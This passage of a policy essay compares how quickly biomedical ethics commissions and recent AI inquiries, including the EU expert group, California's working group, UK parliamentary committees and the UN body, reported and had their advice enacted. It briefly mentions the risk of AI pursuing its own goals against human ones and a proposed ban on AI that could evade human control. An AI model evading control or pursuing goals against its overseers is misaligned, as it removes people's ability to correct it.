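| Counting partial rules | 15 | 33% | 47% | 47% | 61% | 5 years |
| Counting any rule, even a contrary one | 15 | 33% | 53% | 53% | 68% | 23 months |
| Starting the clock at the trigger | 14 | 0% | 7% | 36% | 51% | 8¾ years |

If Britain is an exception, as Franklin believes, an estimate that relies heavily on British cases may overstate how quickly other countries settle these questions. Removing those cases lowers the chance of settlement within ten years from 51 to 36 per cent and lengthens the median wait to nineteen years. So few cases remain that this median is just Ireland's wait.

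Removing the United States raises the ten-year chance from 51 to 70 per cent, a larger change than the previous one and in the opposite direction. Every other government in the record eventually adopted a rule, and the only unfinished report left is the WHO's, which no single government was responsible for adopting. This row probably deserves more weight in a forecast for a parliamentary government with a working majority, and very little in one for Congress.

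Counting partial rules, which follow some of the advice or apply in only part of a country, adds two cases. States were passing laws modelled on the definition of death by 1982, which the calculation counts as a delay of about twelve months. President Bush's limited funding for stem cell research followed the commission's report by 23 months. Clinton's ban on federal money for cloning a child does not count because it preceded the report.

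The median wait falls to 23 months if any enforceable rule counts, including one that goes against the commission's advice. Congress's ban on funding embryo research then counts for both of the reports it contradicted. The main estimate is of how long a government takes to do what its commission advised.

If the clock starts at the trigger, almost all the quick results disappear. No case produced a rule within one year, and only the Australian cloning review did so within two. That review had no trigger, so its clock starts when the committee began work. The same is true of Germany, Canada and Ireland, which makes this row a little too favourable. The five-year and ten-year figures match the main estimate because, on either clock, the same five cases finish within five years, the German Act and the British Act on embryo research follow by year ten, and the WHO report drops out in between.

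### How far to trust fourteen cases

Even if the fourteen cases were a random sample, the estimate would be imprecise. Standard methods give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 58 per cent for the chance of a rule within one year, and roughly 25 to 80 per cent for the chance within ten. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out that commissions' advice nearly always becomes law quickly, or that it never does, but too wide to distinguish a one-in-three chance from an even one.

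The cases are not independent. Two of the four unfinished American reports called for government funding of much the same research, and a third, on stem cells, ran into the same ban. These three are closer to one refusal than to three separate ones. The effective sample is therefore smaller than fourteen, and the intervals are too narrow.

The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that cases that drop out unfinished have the same prospects as those that remain. This is doubtful for the WHO report, because the WHO cannot make binding rules on gene editing by itself and its members have shown little sign of agreeing to any. Assuming that the report might follow Britain's path from month 65 onwards probably overstates its prospects.

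A larger problem is that these cases are not a random sample. They are in the record because somebody wrote about them, and people write about commissions that mattered. The Institute of Medicine asked Gray to study the National Commission and the President's Commission for their lessons, and both were "generally cited as successes". Gray found many failures among their twenty reports, but few people would have studied either commission in such detail if both had had no influence.

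Some failures, such as the NIH panel, become famous, but a report that a ministry filed and forgot is harder to remember than a spectacular rejection, and no literature exists from which to count such reports. Suppose that five more commissions reported on biomedical technologies decades ago, got no rule and left no trace in the literature. Adding them to the fourteen lowers the chance of a rule from 29 to 21 per cent within one year and from 51 to 37 per cent within ten. The estimate would then have no median waiting time, because more than half of the cases would still be waiting at the end. The number five is invented, but it does not seem too high.

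The verdict on a commission can also change with time. In 1988 an NIH panel voted 18 to 3 to lift a moratorium on federally funded transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses. *La Pénible Valse Hésitation* (Charo, 1995) reports that the administration ignored the vote and then extended the moratorium in November 1989. A table compiled that winter would have counted the panel as a failure. But Clinton lifted the moratorium in January 1993, and Congress wrote safeguards much like the panel's into law that June, four and a half years after the report. Adding this case to the fourteen raises the estimated chance of settlement within five years from 36 to 40 per cent, and within ten years from 51 to 54 per cent, so leaving it out made little difference.

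The record also leans towards English-speaking countries, which account for thirteen of the fifteen cases. France is missing, even though it has had a permanent national ethics committee since 1983. Charo thought that French commissions took far longer than American ones to form a position, partly because France has no states in which to try out different laws first. If so, the fourteen-month median may underestimate how long deliberation takes in countries with similar systems.

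When a government appoints a commission on a new technology, a fair forecast is that the commission will report about two years after the event that prompted it. The odds that the government will adopt a rule following the report's recommendations within a decade of the report are roughly even. The plausible range around those odds is wide and extends further below them than above.

### How other official inquiries compare

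British data on public inquiries and royal commissions cover many more cases and do not depend on which ones ethicists remember. A public inquiry investigates an event, such as a fire or a hospital scandal. A royal commission is a temporary body that advises on policy, so it resembles an ethics commission more closely.

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports in *Public inquiries* that inquiries launched since 1990 that have finished took just over three years on average. The shortest lasted 45 days and the longest thirteen years and three months. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* compared ten inquiries, which took from 16 to 84 months. Measured the same way, from announcement to report, Warnock's committee took two years.

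Inquiries have also become slower. Those that finished in the last five years took nearly five years on average, according to a British government calculation that a peer quoted in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). This average and the three-year one cover only finished inquiries, so the three-year figure has the same bias as the 23-month median for adoption. McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025), in *Public inquiries*, counted 27 inquiries under way in December 2025, more than ever before. One is the Covid-19 inquiry, which Boris Johnson announced in May 2021 and which they did not expect to finish before 2027.

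Ethics commissions have good reasons to be quicker than inquiries. An inquiry has to establish what happened and who was to blame, so it must review thousands of documents, hear witnesses, sometimes wait for criminal trials, and give everyone it means to criticise a chance to reply. A commission deciding how long a scientist may keep an embryo can skip nearly all of this. Inquiries with legal powers to compel evidence have taken twice as long as those without.

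Royal commissions have typically taken longer than the fourteen-month median for ethics commissions, and about as long as the Canadian, Irish and WHO bodies, which also had to cover a whole field. In 1979 a minister told the House of Lords that the chairmen of 28 temporary royal commissions since 1950 had served for an average of two and a half years, with a range from five months to five years (Hansard, 1979). The Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* lists 37 set up since 1945. Of the 33 that reported, 20 took at least two years to produce a first report.

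Governments wound up the other four royal commissions, about one in nine, before they reported. The fifteen cases exclude such commissions by design, and this rate offers a rough correction. If ethics commissions failed to report at the same rate, the share of all those appointed whose advice was adopted within ten years of reporting would be about 45 per cent instead of 51.

Figures on what governments do with the advice are scarcer. The Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after a nurse murdered babies at a hospital in Chester, reviewed the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries. McKee and colleagues report that it found public bodies had adopted only 302 of more than 1,400, or about one in five. That is far lower than nine adoptions out of fourteen, but the Thirlwall count covers every recommendation, however minor, whereas the fourteen cases each follow a commission's main answer to one question.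 Some of the gap probably also comes from how the fourteen cases were chosen.

Royal commissions show the same split between quick and very slow adoption. The commission on criminal procedure reported in 1981, and Parliament passed the main resulting legislation in 1984 and 1985. The commission on legal services made 369 recommendations in 1979, and the government replied coolly four years later. The commission's proposal for a junior minister in the Commons took twelve years to carry out. The Institute for Government notes that the influential commissions dealt with areas of law where broad agreement is highly desirable, and that commissions on disputed social policy achieved less.

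## How long official AI inquiries have taken so far

Governments have been appointing bodies to advise them on AI since about 2018. Six of the best known, in Europe, the United States and at the United Nations, published seven reports between 2019 and 2026 that can be timed by the same stages as the biomedical reports. Most of their briefs were broader than, for example, whether researchers may use embryos. Two of the six are committees of British parliamentarians, which fit the definition of an ethics commission only loosely. Study committees in American states offer a larger but rougher sample.

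### Europe's expert group

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, called for experts in March 2018 and appointed 52 of them on 14 June, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The members of this High-Level Expert Group on AI came from universities, companies and civil society, and first met that month.

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments in six weeks. It published its final ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, ten months after its members were appointed.

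The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements, such as human oversight, safety, privacy and transparency, and then a checklist of questions for developers. The guidelines were voluntary. Smuha writes that the Commission wanted more than another list of principles, since plenty already existed, and the checklist was the group's attempt to go further.

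The members disagreed most sharply about whether to discuss artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Commenters were split in the same way. Some thought the draft was too pessimistic about AI in general, and others thought it was too optimistic.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019 that industry dominated the guidelines and that no non-negotiable "red lines" were left in them (Metzinger 2019). *No red lines*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the final text dropped the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and referred to "tensions" between principles. AlgorithmWatch counted 23 members of the expert group from companies, 26 if lobbying associations are included, and four experts in ethics. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's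 *Expert commentary*, Metzinger still considered the result the best document of its kind in the world, but called it "a compromise of which I am not proud".

Industry's holding half the seats probably mattered, but so did the decision to publish a single text that all 52 members could sign. Warnock's committee let a majority recommend a limit while the other members published their dissent. A group that needs nearly all its members to sign will tend to drop any firm prohibition, whoever objects to it.

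### Five years from advice to the AI Act

The group's second report, of 26 June 2019, made 33 recommendations to governments on policy and investment. According to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, the report advocated regulating AI based on risk.

The Commission's policy paper of February 2020 disappointed many of the members. Two of the Commission's ethics experts wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the paper had fewer strong points than they wanted. Some of their colleagues asked why they had worked for a year and a half when the Commission then mostly ignored their detailed proposals.

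The eventual law was closer to the advice. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, sorting uses of AI by risk, with bans on the riskiest and lighter duties for lower-risk uses. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then made several changes, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which the proposal had not covered. The EU published the finished AI Act on 12 July 2024, just over five years after the expert group had recommended regulating by risk. The Commission took about 22 months of that time to propose a bill, and turning the bill into law took the other 39.

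The Act counts as an adoption by the test used for the biomedical cases, because it carries out the group's main advice on how to regulate. The ethics guidelines are harder to classify. They proposed no binding rule to adopt, but several of their seven requirements reappear in the Act as duties on high-risk systems.

Parts of the Act took effect quickly. Eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, became illegal in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Duties on general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people for credit, have taken much longer.

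Those rules depend on technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to a code of practice instead.

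In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The amending law was signed on 8 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the main group of duties would have begun. Those duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. If the new dates hold, the Act will be fully in effect nine years after the expert group's advice.

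In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels gave itself more time without fixing this. People who think the Act demands too little object to the delay, because someone refused a loan by a scoring system must wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection.

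The delay took eight months to pass, while the Act itself took more than three years. In biomedicine, too, amending an existing law has taken less time than writing a first one.

### California's year

California produced a frontier AI law much faster. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and announced that a small group of experts would help the state work out better guardrails. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

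*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out as a draft in March 2025 and, after a round of comments, in final form on 17 June, eight and a half months after the veto. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It takes no position on any particular bill.

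Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, amended his pending bill, SB 53, to follow much of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require independent audits, but developers must say how far they use outside assessors.

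That is faster than any of the biomedical cases, even the Australian cloning review, which was the quickest at eighteen months. The veto is the better starting point because it made the governor appoint the group, and the same test was applied to Tuskegee and the Warnock inquiry. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would make the wait almost three years, and California would look less exceptional.

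Several things that sped up the fast biomedical cases were present in California. The legislature had already shown that it would pass a frontier AI law, a sponsor had a bill ready, and the governor needed something to sign after rejecting the previous attempt. Newsom had also asked the working group only how the state should regulate frontier models, so its members did not have to decide whether anyone should build them.

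### Committees in thirty-one states

Most American committees on AI have had broader and less contentious briefs. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched all fifty states for official AI committees and found that 31 states had created one and 18 of those had published a report.

At least seven state committees reported in the calendar year they were set up, and at least seven more reported the following year. Vermont's, which started in 2018, took two years. The dates give only years, so they can't provide a median in months, but most of these reports evidently took well under two years. Thirteen states had a committee but no report, a much higher proportion than the one in nine British royal commissions that never reported. The comparison is unfair, though, because many of the thirteen committees may have been new.

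A report is easier to finish if it avoids the worst disagreements, and the contents of these reports suggest that many committees avoided them. The reports ran from five pages to a hundred. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a reason for the committee's existence, 11 gave economic growth, and ten gave better government services. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks in almost every field, and they mentioned no risks for agriculture.

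Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with a database of risks drawn from 65 research documents. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48 per cent of the research documents covered. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13 per cent of the reports and 57 per cent of the documents. The gap is partly due to how the documents were selected, because the research documents were chosen for listing risks, whereas a state committee may have been asked how to use chatbots in public offices. Even so, these committees gave legislators little guidance on what to do about frontier AI.

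Migineishvili and colleagues cite research showing that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees' advice may not have led to those laws, because states whose politicians already care about AI are more likely both to set up a committee and to pass such laws.

### Britain: three reports and no bill

In July 2024 the UK government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, that it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so, although three official bodies had reported on AI that autumn.

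The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took fourteen months to complete its AI inquiry, which opened in July 2025 and ended with a report on 14 September 2026. The committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, because existing laws are patchy and let companies that develop AI pass liability to those that use it. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts twenty formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

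The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had reported four days earlier. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had announced it in September 2025, so it took just under a year. According to *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, the commissioners emphasised responsibility for a system throughout its life, including how hospitals use it, rather than a single check before sale. This commission may have better prospects than the others because its question is narrow and the body that appointed it already has powers over the products concerned, as the American health department had over fetal research in 1975.

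The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was quicker than either. It opened an inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Its eleven members agreed a report on 10 November and published it on 18 November, five weeks after the first hearing. That slightly understates the time they needed, because they drew on evidence from an earlier inquiry in April.

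The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British oversight of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The state has no power to demand access to a model before release, require incident reports, or stop a deployment. The committee recommended action on each gap, including new legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

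The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Twelve days after *Guardrails for growth* appeared, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. This was one of four principles he proposed, along with openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek agreement on the principles, as a "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, but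 no AI bill.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report. In the transcript, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credits a letter from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The committee may have helped, but the timing does not prove it.

The case for starting with international principles is reasonable but weaker than it looks. As the business committee noted, companies in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the reach of British law. But Britain has already signed an international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and has not ratified it. The human rights committee wants the bill partly to give the convention effect. President Trump had also told the UN General Assembly in September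 that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If the bill has to wait for the G20, its timing depends partly on governments that don't want such an agreement.

### The United Nations and the weapons talks

The UN's advisory body on AI reported quickly, but governments have been slow to agree. The secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from around the world. It published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, eleven months after it began.

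*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, made seven recommendations, mostly for new institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries. It did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers. Days later, world leaders endorsed the panel and the dialogue in a broader agreement on digital technology, and the General Assembly formally created both in August 2025. This was quick by UN standards, but neither body can make binding decisions.

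For thirteen years, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The members agreed in November 2013 to start the talks. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which was that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons too.

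Support for going further was wide by 29 October 2026, when 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the convention's review conference proposed negotiating for fifteen days a year and producing a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish the draft in 2027.

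The conference met in Geneva in November and gave experts two years to develop rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can outweigh the 163 governments that voted for the resolution, whereas Warnock's committee and the British Parliament needed only majorities.

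### Reports come faster, but laws may not

The table leaves out the state committees, for which only years are available, and the weapons talks, which are negotiations rather than advice.

| Report | Work began | Published | Months | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, ethics guidelines | Jun 2018 | Apr 2019 | 10 | Voluntary; no rule proposed |
| EU expert group, policy recommendations | Jun 2018 | Jun 2019 | 12 | AI Act, 60 months later |
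| UN advisory body | Oct 2023 | Sep 2024 | 11 | Panel and dialogue created; no binding rule |
| California working group | Sep 2024 | Jun 2025 | 8½ | Statute, 3½ months later |
| Human rights committee, Britain | Jul 2025 | Sep 2026 | 14 | No bill |
| Healthcare commission, Britain | Sep 2025 | Sep 2026 | 11½ | Under three months old |
| Business committee, Britain | Oct 2026 | Nov 2026 | 1 | No bill |

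The median deliberation time for the AI reports is eleven months, compared with fourteen for the biomedical reports. The difference is small, and the six American biomedical reports took a median of only eight. The contrast is clearer among the slowest reports. None of the AI reports took longer than fourteen months, while seven of the fifteen biomedical ones did, including two that took more than four years. No government has yet given an AI body as long or as broad a task as Canada's royal commission had. The list also consists of prominent bodies, so slow or abandoned inquiries are less likely to be on it.

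These inquiries have also been quick to set up. The EU took three months from its call for experts to the appointments, Newsom named the working group's leaders on the day of the veto, and the two parliamentary committees already had members.

Adoption is harder to compare, because only two of the seven reports have led to a binding rule that follows the advice. Those two resemble the two groups of biomedical cases. California's rule came after three and a half months, and the state already had a bill, as Australia did after the Lockhart Review. The EU's rule came after five years, almost exactly as long as West Germany took over embryos, because the EU was writing its first comprehensive law on the subject. The three British reports are less than three months old. Only two of the fourteen biomedical reports had produced a rule by that age, so the lack of results so far is no sign of failure.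 The 2024 promise of a British bill is a worse sign, because it has gone unfulfilled for more than two years.

A quick inquiry can also fail to produce a usable consensus. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that the Canadian government's advisers disagreed about whether to legislate. Industry groups wanted a light-touch approach, while academics wanted a law immediately. The previous Parliament had already failed to pass an AI law.

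### Principles first, limits later

The National Commission wrote its rules on fetal research first and published the principles behind them three years later. The EU's expert group instead started with four principles on which nearly everyone could agree, such as fairness and the prevention of harm, and left the rules to legislators. A developer can accept all four and still not know what is forbidden. The weapons talks also produced principles first, in 2019, and had reached no decision in 2026 on whether there should be a binding rule.

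The Commission and the legislators wrote specific prohibitions into the AI Act after the expert group had taken the words "red lines" out of its guidelines. Most of these prohibitions concern particular uses of AI, such as social scoring. They don't limit how capable or how independent of human control a system may become.

California's working group asked what developers should disclose, not how much risk they may impose on other people. Under the resulting law, each large developer writes its own safety framework. The business committee came closer to the moral question by listing the lack of any definition of acceptable harm as the first of its ten gaps. It said a government accountable to Parliament must make that decision. Warnock's committee, by contrast, proposed a specific limit in days and let Parliament vote on it.

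Only the human rights committee proposed an outright limit on the most capable systems. Rijo quotes its recommendation to prohibit very powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risks "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. This answers a moral question but would be difficult to enforce as it stands. An inspector can count an embryo's days since fertilisation, but developers and regulators will disagree about whether a given model risks evading control, and they may find out only after someone has built it. The committee proposed a public consultation to draw up the precise list of banned practices, so the hardest part would begin only after ministers had accepted the report.

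## How well the historical estimate carries over to AI

Verity Harding, a former global head of policy at Google DeepMind who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, makes the fullest case for treating frontier AI as Britain treated embryos. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, her book *AI Needs You* rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb and looks for lessons in the space race, IVF and the internet. Harding writes in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* that scientists and politicians in all three cases worked with the public to guide the change. She argues that Warnock's committee set clear moral limits on IVF early, and that researchers and companies invested in Britain because they knew what was allowed.

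In January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe put a similar idea to ministers, saying that the AI Security Institute was asking what models do, but somebody also had to ask what they should do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). She made the same request about superintelligence later that month, and the minister replied that the institute already studied the implications of AI and published its findings (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

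MPs at first voted heavily for a ban, so Baroness Harding is too generous in crediting Warnock's committee with settling the debate and public opinion. Industry got clear limits in 1984 but stable rules only in 1990.

A better argument for the comparison is that the leaders of the main AI developers are asking for regulation, which industries rarely do, as Zoë Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. British embryologists did too, campaigning for a licensing system because they feared a ban. Their support was a large part of why the law passed and lasted.

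Franklin, however, finds that Britain is the exception, and sees fast-growing fertility markets, slow policy and frequent stalemate elsewhere. Germany has a rigid law whose principles are losing public support, and the United States has a patchwork of state rules. Britain's wait of six and a quarter years is the median for the fourteen cases, but it was unusual in getting a comprehensive law that people went on accepting. Franklin thinks this was partly because the law did not rest on any absolute principle. Another government could appoint a philosopher to chair an inquiry, as Britain did, more easily than it could get a law like that.

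### A limit that an inspector can check

Warnock's committee could tie its limit to the primitive streak, which appears in every normally developing embryo at about the same age. Nobody has found an equivalent event in the development of an AI system. Models improve unevenly, with no fixed order of stages.

One candidate threshold is the point at which AI can do AI research without people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as one good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. This is a real threshold, but only the company could tell when it had crossed it, and it might choose not to disclose that.

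AI's lack of a natural marker would matter less if there were a good quantity to count. The law on embryo research needed certainty, and Warnock wrote in 2017 that its limit of fourteen days "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different" (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*).

Legislators have already tried a numerical threshold for AI. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, puts a general-purpose model in its strictest class if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. An inspector can check that figure, but developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computing, so the threshold corresponds to a different level of ability each year.

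Another possible number is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50 per cent time horizon. These statistical estimates have wide margins. For example, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

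Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of, say, forty hours would lead to disputes over every model near it.

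A commission on AI could still choose a line by convention and defend it as useful, but it would lack the biological argument that, according to the Warnock committee's secretary, persuaded most of that committee's members. This is likely to slow both agreement and legislation.

### Who can withhold permission

Britain requires a licence for embryo research, while American governments mostly withheld federal money for it, which left private clinics largely alone. Frontier AI companies also raise their money privately, so by default they are in the same position.

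Medicine and software development also differ as professions. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's argument that doctors have a shared goal, a long tradition of ethical codes and licences they can lose, while software developers have none of these. The paper also cites an experiment that gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and found no evidence that their profession's code of ethics affected their decisions.

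This is a strong objection to relying on principles, but a weaker one to regulating frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) noted that only a handful of companies were competitive at the leading edge, so a regulator could supervise them without licensing every programmer. But the institute also argues that harms often depend on how a particular hospital or council uses a model, and such a regulator would miss many of these. The existing regulators of medicines, transport and finance are better placed to deal with them than a new licensing body would be.

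AI lacks this mechanism, but a legislature could create one. In the biomedical record, the slow cases were the first comprehensive statutes, which took between five and nineteen years.

A commission also needs evidence. McLaren could explain to her colleagues what embryologists knew, but much of the best evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a fair reason, since it wanted to avoid helping other developers. An official inquiry with no power to demand documents would face the same obstacle, and its readers would have to trust conclusions they could not check.

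### Rules that stop at the border

A country can regulate embryo research even if its neighbours disagree. Patients may travel for a treatment that is illegal at home, but an experiment in a foreign laboratory puts nobody in Britain at risk. An AI model trained in the United States or China can be used in Britain the day it is released, and a dangerous one could do damage in Britain even if it had no customers there.

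National law can still cover the sale and use of AI, as the EU's does, but it can do little to stop somebody abroad from building a system. Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* quotes a speech in which Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable and backed Baroness Harding's commission instead. But any limit the commission recommended on building such systems would be just as hard to enforce.

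Verity Harding offers the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the middle of the Cold War, as a precedent for governing AI. A reviewer of her book in Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* objects that companies are driving AI and states can't keep up with them. That objection is only partly right, because the companies still operate under some government's laws. The harder problem is getting the governments to agree. Only one of the fourteen biomedical cases, heritable gene editing, needed many countries to act together, and countries still have not agreed on a rule more than five years after the WHO committee's advice. The historical estimate is therefore probably too optimistic for a limit on building AI, as opposed to selling or using it.

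### What changes while a commission sits

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The rise took fourteen months, two-thirds of the time Warnock's committee spent deliberating. The British human rights committee's AI inquiry also ran from July 2025 to September 2026.

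The length of tasks that AI can finish has grown quickly too. METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 (recorded in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

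If that rate continued, task length would grow about fifteenfold during a median deliberation of fourteen months and more than fiftyfold during one as long as Warnock's. A commission that took as long as Warnock's could begin when models were able to do a week's work and report when they were able to do a year's. A limit set at ten times current ability would start to constrain developers after about twelve months, whereas the fourteen-day limit constrained nobody for a quarter of a century after it became law.

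Expert testimony would also go out of date. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The model that reached twelve hours came out within weeks, and by November the time horizon was about 40 hours.

There is good reason to doubt that such numbers reflect performance on ordinary work. METR's update also included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

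*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only eighteen months of progress. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, a commission would have more time than the benchmarks imply, though still much less than Warnock had.

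Lord Tarassenko instead saw the pace of AI as a reason to consider a commission. After the second International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that capabilities were improving faster than anticipated, he asked the government whether it was time to appoint an expert commission (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Faster progress increases a government's need for advice, but it also makes that advice go out of date sooner.

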